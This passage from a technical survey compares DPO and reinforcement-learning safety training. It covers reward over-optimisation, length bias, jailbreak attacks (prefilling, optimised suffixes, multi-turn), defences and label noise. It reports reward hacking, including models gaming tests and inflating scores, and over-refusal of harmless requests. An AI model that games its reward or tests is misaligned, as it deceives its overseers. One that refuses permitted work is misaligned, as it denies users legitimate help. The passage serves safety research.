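The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, which only requires the two refusals to be equally likely. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets this condition, and so does (0, 0, 1), which always gives the instructions. The log-ratios are undefined at a probability of zero, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Real datasets leave far more undetermined, because each pair constrains only one difference between two answers out of an enormous number of possible ones. The failure can also occur without contradictory preferences. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two paths through a tree of choices. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both paths became less likely and some paths outside the data gained substantial probability. Likelihood displacement in language models can have the same result.

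A reward model fitted to the two contradictory preferences also learns nothing about the instructions, but if it gives all three answers the same score, the KL penalty returns the policy to one third for each. The instructions become common only if the reward model scores them too highly. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 3 would raise their probability to 91%. RLHF therefore over-optimises because of wrong scores, which developers can look for and correct, whereas DPO can make an unseen answer common without any wrong score. In practice, how the network generalises and the limited length of training usually prevent the extreme case.

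### Length as a shortcut

Length is the best-known feature that training exploits. People often prefer longer answers, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that reward models learn this bias. The policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers than necessary.

DPO has the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which answers kept getting longer during DPO training, although the win rate stopped improving after a certain point. They measured how much of the implicit reward length alone explains, by fitting

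$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

to answers sampled from each model, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. If $\gamma = 0.02$, an extra 100 tokens go with an increase of 2 in the log-ratio, so training has raised the probability of the longer answer about 7 times as much as that of the shorter one. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model, and in models that stayed closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features. If so, a stronger KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts but may make it depend more on length.

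Correcting for length does not solve over-optimisation. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a length penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still rose and then fell, and over-optimisation may have become worse. The policy can presumably exploit features other than length. Many benchmarks now report length-adjusted win rates, which make the evaluation fairer but don't change what the model learns.

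Length bias could also affect safety, because a refusal is often much shorter than an answer that gives harmful instructions. A reward model that favours long answers would underrate short refusals, and training might lead the policy to pad its refusals or to comply more often.

### Judges inside the training loop

Errors in a learned scorer can also affect online DPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied this with story writing. The scorers were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

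The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed test set, but they usually trained worse policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating from the gold judge. Between the peak and the final checkpoint, ratings fell by an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. In one run with a reasoning judge, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. Training the judge for longer could also hurt, since a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

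The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The verdict-only judges' advantage may also depend on the gold judge, which gave only verdicts too. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from verdict-only training in 42 pairs, close to an even split. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only checkpoint opened with the same line.

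In these online runs, weakening the regularisation from $\beta = 0.1$ to $\beta = 0.002$ raised the peak gold rating from about 378 to at least 1,122. In the offline experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, loose constraints led to early decline. The difference may arise because online training collects new comparisons on the policy's current answers, which can penalise bad answers as they become common. But the online runs lasted only 260 steps, so a decline could have come later.

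### When the score measures safety

None of the curves above plots attack success rate or over-refusal, so we don't know whether safety rises and falls in the same way. A policy that over-optimises a harmlessness score may not become more harmful, because refusing everything is an easy way to score highly. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists overly cautious refusals as a form of over-optimisation. The OpenAI policy that refused every harmless request in testing is an example.

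*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using a set of harmless, risky and ambiguous requests combined from nine safety benchmarks. It compared the training reward with whether the answer met the goal of the task. The main failures were refusing harmless requests, inventing visual evidence and repeating a template answer. An evaluation that counts only refusals would miss invented evidence, because a model can invent evidence and still make the right decision about whether to refuse.

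Developers can often inspect an automatic test and close its loopholes, but a preference model's errors are harder to find because they are spread across many kinds of answer. A coding model might game the tests that check its program by editing them or by writing code that passes only those tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that on one benchmark for models that use tools, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey warns against combining such rates across benchmarks, and these figures are weak evidence of how often training exploits a preference model's errors.

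### Stronger limits on drift

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself, and this lowers the limit to roughly 11 times.

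Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. In the likelihood margin, it replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

χPO also clips the margin so that extreme ratios cannot dominate. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer half the time and a harmful one 5% of the time. The data has no comparisons involving the harmful answer, and its implicit reward is wrongly 1, compared with 0.5 for the decent answer and 0 for everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO policy gives the harmful answer 94% of the time. The χPO policy gives the harmful answer 26% of the time and the decent answer 72% of the time.

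Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the results with baseline summaries:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

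With the best settings for each method, the results are almost the same. χPO's main advantage is that poor settings do much less damage, although it also lost quality after four passes at the higher $\beta$. A developer who already tunes $\beta$ and stops early may therefore gain little from χPO.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a common remedy for likelihood displacement, adding a supervised term to DPO, does not in general prevent over-optimisation. The harmful answer in the example never appears in the data, so raising the probability of the chosen answers does not correct the harmful answer's implicit reward.

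Other token-level remedies are designed to limit drift. The importance-sampling method from 2025 reweights the fixed dataset. Even with weak regularisation, it kept the KL divergence low and avoided the usual decline in win rate. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts $\beta$ for each pair, raising it where the preference label looks uncertain. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its best result was better than DPO's.

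Researchers disagree about how much such methods can reduce over-optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. Huang and colleagues treat much of it as a flaw in the algorithms. They prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a bound that also depends on how well the data covers the best policy. The two positions are compatible, since no guarantee of this kind helps a policy find good answers that the data doesn't cover at all.

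### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true value plus error and analyses the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the reference model, the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy copies the reference model, except that it gives answers with a reward above $t$ with probability $10/t$. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more. If $t$ is 1,000, the policy gives such answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence is 0.08. If $t$ is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is only 0.00015. The average reward is then high and the KL penalty is close to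 zero, but almost every answer is the same as before. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy is no better than the reference model.

The KL penalty prevents this when the reward has a light tail. If the reward exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit. In practice, the error is probably not independent of the true value.

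They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average reward by only 0.026. This kind of failure therefore looks unlikely with those reward models, but a more powerful search or another reward model could give a different result.

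If the reward is bounded, no single answer can dominate the average. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, because the policy can learn to give answers that wrongly score close to 1.

### Ensembles, constraints and new labels

Several reward models together can be harder to exploit than one. If three models score a strange answer 5, 1 and 0.5, a cautious developer could train on the minimum, 0.5, instead of the average, 2.2. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles and similar cautious methods reduce over-optimisation. The title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), includes the qualification that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the minimum does not help when all the models make the same mistake, such as overrating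 long answers. Fisch and colleagues avoided this only by giving each model a different length bias.

Constraining the harm score, as Safe RLHF does, limits how far it is over-optimised, because once the policy meets the constraint, training puts less pressure on it to reach extremely low harm scores. The helpfulness score has no such limit, which may be why the policy trained with Safe RLHF learned to inflate it.

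Chittepu and colleagues compared their stricter method, HC-RLHF, with Safe RLHF in a similar way. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, HC-RLHF's answer had the higher reward score in 70% of the cases where the cost model rated both methods' answers safe. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55%, tied 15% and lost 30%, so it kept most of its lead under a judge that had no part in training. GPT-4 also preferred HC-RLHF on harmlessness, by 46% to 29%.

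Developers can also collect new preference labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. This addresses the main cause of over-optimisation in RLHF, because the reward model is trained on the kind of answers the policy now produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each round. For DPO, new labels on current answers add constraints where the original data had none, but they require the sampling and labelling that offline training was meant to avoid.

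## Does safety hold against adversarial prompts, and at what cost in refusals?

A model that refuses plain harmful requests may comply once someone disguises them. Some attacks give the request a fictional or professional pretext, some spread it over a long conversation, and suffix attacks add a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which is easy for anyone who runs an open model. Training against such attacks can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

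### Why safety can rest on an answer's opening words

Prefilling attacks succeed because safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) showed this with early Llama and Gemma models. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Starting the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, even though these models had no safety training. Pretraining had already taught them that refusals tend to continue as refusals, so safety training only had to make the opening more likely.

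This protection fails when an attacker replaces the opening of the model's answer. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

A token-level loss allows this shortcut. Suppose training raises the probability that the model starts its answer to the text-message question with a refusal from 5% to 95%, and lowers the probability that it starts with "Sure" from 90% to 1%. If all later token probabilities stay the same, the log-probability of the refusal rises by 2.9 and the log-probability of the spying instructions falls by 4.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.389. An attacker who starts the answer with "Sure" still gets the same instructions as before training.

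Qi and colleagues point out that RLHF allows it too, because the reward model scores only answers that the policy writes. If the policy starts to comply once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 500 answers has about a 5% chance of containing an example to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their gradients on early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration for training on ordinary refusals.

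*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, as it was in the models of 2024. It proposes that a model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. *Alignment-weighted DPO* reports a related weakness. Switching off the neurons most important for reasoning made a model much worse at reasoning but hardly changed its safety, which suggests that its refusals did not depend on working out why a request was harmful.

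Training at either level can affect tokens well past the start of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with training in stages. On tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, the staged version raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. It also made prefilling attacks less effective. *SAVeR²* (2026) used verifiable rewards to train reasoning models. Their token probabilities differed strongly from the base model's throughout the answer on safety prompts, but stayed close to them on general prompts.

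### Teaching a model to return to a refusal

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, attribute part of DPO's weakness under attack to its gradient. DPO scales each update by $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, even if the margin grew only because the harmful answer became less likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used. If training lowers the log-probability of the spying instructions by 12 and leaves that of the refusal unchanged, the margin is 6 and the weight is 0.0025. DPO then almost stops pushing the refusal up, although the refusal is no more likely than before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the instructions would have to fall by 60 to have the same effect. The researchers also criticise DPO for not explicitly penalising answers outside the pair.

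Their method, DOOR, separates learning to refuse from unlearning harmful content:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,\le k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_s$ is the safe answer, $y_h$ is the harmful one, and $y_{h,\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of $y_h$, with $k$ chosen at random. The first term trains the model to refuse after starting a harmful answer. For example, the model might be given the text-message question followed by the first ten tokens of the spying instructions, and learn to continue with the refusal. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely, and its effect weakens as that answer becomes less likely. In the example above, the coefficient on the harmful answer has dropped from 1 to 0.005, while the coefficient on the refusal is still 1.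 To get enough harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply and sampled from it.

A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ is unknown, so a DPO-trained model is used instead, and the log-ratio between this model and the reference model is the proxy reward for each token. With $\tau = 5$, a token that is 32 times as likely under the DPO-trained model as under the reference model gets a weight of 2. The weights tended to emphasise words such as "cannot" that turn an answer back towards refusal.

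The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming:

| Training | Prefilling | Suffix attack | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
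| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

Most of the protection against prefilling came from training on refusals that follow harmful openings, since fine-tuning on those examples alone did nearly as well as DOOR. Adding the unlearning term helped more against suffix attacks than against prefilling. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave safe tokens a lower probability than the original model did, which fits the evidence on likelihood displacement.

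None of the likelihood-based methods did much against multi-turn attacks, and their training data contained no long conversations. Representation rerouting, which alters the model's internal representations of harmful content, was far better against both these and suffix attacks, without increasing refusals. Choosing only between token-level and reward-level objectives therefore leaves out some of the strongest defences.

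W-DOOR refused more harmless requests than DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly cut openings were harmless, so the model learned to switch to a refusal unnecessarily. Longer training did not increase over-refusal. For W-DOOR on the smaller Gemma model, over-refusal and the success rate of prefilling attacks both fell over ten passes through the data. The XSTest figures are useful only for comparing rows, because even the original model's refusal rate is much higher than other studies report for similar models.

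### A blind spot in both networks

Reinforcement learning cannot correct a policy's unsafe answers if the reward model does not score them below safe ones. If a refusal and disguised instructions for spying get the same score, training does not push the policy towards the refusal. If the instructions score slightly higher, training makes them more common.

Liang, Ma and colleagues, in *ARES*, search for these joint failures and then repair both networks. A separate language model writes a harmful request with a plausible pretext, along with one harmful answer and one safe answer. The policy answers the request too, and a judge model rates how harmful its answer is. What happens next depends on which network failed:

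- If the policy's answer is safe but the reward model overrates the prepared harmful answer, the example goes into the reward model's training data.
- If the policy complies and the reward model gives its answer a low score, the prompt goes into the policy's reinforcement learning.
- If the policy complies and the reward model scores its answer highly, the example goes into both.

The search uses themes and pretexts more often after they have exposed failures. The repair starts with the reward model, because the policy would otherwise train on the same faulty scores.

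Liang and colleagues applied this to a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The baseline used the same two-stage repair with about 10,800 general pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, while ARES used 4,000 examples from its own search:

| | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
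| Safe answers, *PKU-SafeRLHF* prompts | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Repairing the reward model as well as the policy seems to have made the policy's answers safer. When the researchers repaired only the policy, using 3,000 prompts from the same kind of search, 86% of its HarmBench answers were safe. When they repaired both, using 2,000 examples, 91% were safe.

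A second search on the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%, but it used the same kind of attack that had supplied the training data. ARES covers single requests in ordinary language and does not target optimised suffixes, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. The search also misses any harm that the judge fails to recognise. On a sample of 100 answers, three human annotators agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, which is much better than judges have done on some other adversarial data.

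### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A judge can also supply the training signal directly, either by scoring each answer or by choosing the better of two. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues for the second method because safety has no natural unit, and a judge may score equally safe answers differently in different contexts. Training can then exploit these scoring errors. In a comparison, the judge only has to decide which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

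The paper's method, AdvGame, trains an attacker model and a defender model together. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, and the defender sees only the rewritten version and gives two answers. For a harmful request, the judge picks the answer that better steers the user towards safe, related information. For a harmless one, it picks the more helpful answer. The attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it learns to make each kind look like the other. Its reward isn't simply the opposite of the defender's, because the attacker could then succeed by getting the defender to write gibberish.

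Both models learn through online DPO or IPO. On Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts fell from 69.6% to 8.5% when the judge compared answers directly, and to 30.8% when it scored each answer separately and the higher score decided the pair. On HarmBench, the rates were 4.7% with comparisons and 14.1% with scores. Both runs used the same loss, so the difference came from whether the judge compared the answers or scored them.

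This is good evidence for comparisons, though it comes from one model and the paper does not claim that the result holds universally. The choice of which copies of the models wrote the answers mattered even more. Normally, these were copies whose weights were running averages over recent training steps. When the current models wrote the answers instead, the WildJailbreak rate was 49.5%. Leaving the attacker untrained mattered less, with a rate of 16.6%.

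### DPO and reinforcement learning on both measures

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared DPO with reinforcement learning on a separately trained reward model and reported both attack success and over-refusal. The nearest comparison is between two versions of AdvGame. One used DPO with the judge's comparisons, and the other used GRPO with the judge's scores as rewards. The first two columns below are attack success rates on adversarial prompts, and the last two are the shares of harmless requests that the model answered:

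| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama, DPO | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% |

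Qwen was safer after DPO, but Llama was safer after GRPO. The same was true when the researchers optimised attack suffixes against each finished model. These attacks succeeded against Qwen 25.3% of the time after DPO and 32.9% after GRPO. Against Llama, they succeeded 24.4% of the time after DPO and 9.4% after GRPO. The DPO version of Llama also complied with 42.0% of a collection of jailbreak prompts from the internet, compared with 0.3% for the GRPO version.

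The GRPO version of Llama became much less helpful as it became safer. It failed to answer more than half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7, while the DPO version's rose to 41.0. We can't attribute these differences to the level of the objective, because the two versions also received different kinds of verdict. The judge was a general language model prompted for scores, so the results may not carry over to a reward model fitted to preference pairs.

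The Llama results also show why one test of over-refusal is not enough. After DPO, Llama answered more of XSTest's harmless requests, which contain alarming words, but far fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are structured like jailbreaks. The researchers attribute the drop to the Llama attacker, which was probably too weak to write enough harmless requests that looked like attacks.

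### The price of a low attack success rate

The broadest recent comparison of over-refusal is the study of eight model families by Cherednichenko and Klypa, which covers only token-level losses. OR-Bench tests over-refusal in the same way as XSTest, and a judge model rated answer quality on AlpacaEval from 1 to 5. These are averages over the eight models:

| Training | HarmBench attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Answer quality |
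|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

The DPO and SafeDPO models refused more often and also gave poorer answers. For example, when asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the DPO version of Mistral called this illegal and refused, repeating its first two sentences word for word, while the Suan version listed steps.

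IPO preserved answer quality but had a smaller average gain in safety. Llama-3.1 was an exception, where IPO reduced attack success from 39.1% to 9.9% and refused only 4.2% of the XSTest requests, close to Suan's 8.2% and 6.2%. On Qwen-3, it reduced attack success only from 35.6% to 28.5%.

Suan has the best balance in this table, although the comparison favoured it. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan partly on XSTest and AlpacaEval but ran the other methods with their published default settings. They tested plain harmful requests and left jailbreaks to future work, so Suan's low attack success rate is not evidence that it resists disguised requests.

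A low attack success rate shows only that a model rarely gives harmful answers to the prompts in the test. The model may have become better at recognising harm, but it may also refuse more of everything or have lost the ability to write useful text. In the table, DPO's attack success rate is 21.5 points lower than IPO's, but its XSTest refusal rate is 18.2 points higher, so much of the difference may come from refusing more readily. Suan's attack success rate is 14.7 points lower than IPO's with almost the same refusal rates, which is better evidence that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO damaged Llama-3.1's answers so badly that the attack success rate can't be used to judge safety.

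If an evaluation includes no harmless prompts, a model that refuses most harmless requests can rank first. LifelongSA, one of the defences that *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses for comparison, had an attack success rate of 0.1% on WildJailbreak but answered only 11.2% of that dataset's harmless prompts.

Developers can reduce over-refusal at either level by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Liang and colleagues left such data out of ARES, the share of safe answers on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests almost doubled, from 10% to 19%.

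## Do wrong labels and unfamiliar prompts favour one level?

Preference datasets contain wrong labels, and users send prompts unlike anything in the training data. Yang and colleagues report that their reward-level method handles wrong labels best, but their reward model was trained on data without the errors they added for the test. A small experiment trained a method from each level, DPO and PPO, on the same wrong labels. Both got worse, and correcting the loss helped both. The choice of loss has also made a bigger difference than the choice of level on unfamiliar prompts.

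### How a wrong label misleads DPO

Suppose that annotators always prefer the refusal to the spying instructions, but that 20% of the labels in the dataset are wrong. Suppose also that the dataset has many similar pairs, that the model treats them alike, and that its margin in favour of the refusal has reached 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. A flipped pair marks the instructions as chosen, so its margin is −2 and its weight is 0.881. DPO concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly, and here those are the labelling errors. The average push towards the refusal is

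$$0.8 \times 0.119 - 0.2 \times 0.881 = -0.081$$

so training now narrows the margin. It settles at 1.39, where $\sigma(m) = 0.8$ and the policy's preference matches the share of correct labels.

Random errors at a rate below 50% therefore weaken the preference for the refusal without reversing it, as long as the model treats similar pairs alike. A model that memorises individual pairs can learn to favour the instructions wherever the label is wrong. An explicit reward model has the same weakness because developers fit it with the same loss, and its score gap on these labels would also settle at 1.39.

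### Correcting the loss

Write $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair, and $\varepsilon$ for the probability that a label is wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the loss over both possible orders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

cDPO is the soft-target loss with the same target, $1-\varepsilon$, for every pair. It limits how far any single label can widen the margin, but *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that it does not recover the loss on correct labels. In the example, the target of 0.8 applies to data in which only 80% of the labels are correct, so the policy's preference for the refusal settles at $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This is lower than with plain DPO because cDPO adds uncertainty to labels that already contain the errors.

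Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the loss for the opposite order instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a 20% flip rate this is $1.333\,\ell(m) - 0.333\,\ell(-m)$. With a margin of 2 in favour of the refusal, $\ell(2) = 0.127$ and $\ell(-2) = 2.127$. The rDPO loss is then −0.540 for a correctly labelled pair and 2.794 for a flipped one. The average is

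$$0.8 \times (-0.540) + 0.2 \times 2.794 = 0.127$$

which is exactly the DPO loss on a correct label. The same thing happens at any margin and any flip rate below 50%. When we average over correct and flipped labels, the coefficient of $\ell(m)$ is $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$, and the two terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel.

The correction has drawbacks. rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with correct labels, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds. That is 2.8 times as much at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. Developers also have to know the flip rate or tune it. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which never falls below 0.33 at a 20% flip rate. So if the model can fit each pair separately, the loss has no minimum and training keeps widening every margin, including those of the flipped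 pairs.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating the flip rate. Their loss, Dr.DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}\right]$$

Dr.DPO's gradient multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a second factor, proportional to $e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}$, which is small for pairs that the model fits badly, in effect treating them as mislabelled. A lower $\beta'$ makes the discount steeper, and a very high one recovers ordinary DPO. With the default of $\beta' = 1$, the factor is proportional to $\sigma(m)$, so a pair's total weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. A correct pair with a margin of 2 and a flipped pair with a margin of −2 therefore get equal weight, and the update follows whichever label is more common.

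The table compares the losses in the example, with a margin of 2 and 20% of the labels wrong. The numbers leave out the common factor $\beta$:

| Loss | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Average push towards the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all labels correct | 0.119 | – | 0.119 |
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.081 |
| cDPO | −0.081 | 0.681 | −0.201 |
| rDPO | 0.453 | 1.214 | 0.119 |
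| Dr.DPO | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.086 |

Dr.DPO can treat real disagreement as labelling error. If 60% of annotators prefer a short refusal and 40% prefer a longer one, DPO settles at a margin of 0.41, but Dr.DPO with $\beta' = 1$ keeps increasing the margin in favour of the majority's choice. It also gives less weight to difficult pairs with correct labels. If the model wrongly favours spying instructions written as a scene in a novel, a correct label on such a pair looks like a mistake, although training on that pair would help the model most.

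### Tests with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data after swapping the two answers in a random share of the pairs. They measured how often the implicit reward ranked unaltered test pairs correctly:

| Loss | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
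| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% |

Dr.DPO was the most accurate at every level of noise, but it had most of its lead before any labels were flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, it lost 7.4 points and DPO lost 8.4. The researchers suggest that the original dataset already contains errors. Chowdhury and colleagues' results support this, since rDPO worked best on the same data with an assumed flip rate of 10%.

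The win rates, judged by GPT-4, are harder to interpret. Dr.DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of a few points in these win rates may not mean much.

With 40% of the preference labels flipped, DPO still performed much worse than with unaltered labels, even when a lower $\beta$ weakened the KL constraint. Lowering $\beta$ did help when the reference model had been fine-tuned on poor data, because the policy needed to move further from a bad starting point.

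TLRS-DPO, a newer token-level method that penalises outlier tokens in rejected answers, lost only 2.9% in performance when Ji and Wan flipped 20% of the labels.

### One method at both levels

Yang and colleagues argue that correcting for bad data is not enough, because how a model settles into its parameters also matters. Suppose two models have equally low losses, but the curvature of the loss around the parameters is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. Moving the parameters by 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Noisy labels or a change in the prompts could plausibly disturb the second model more.

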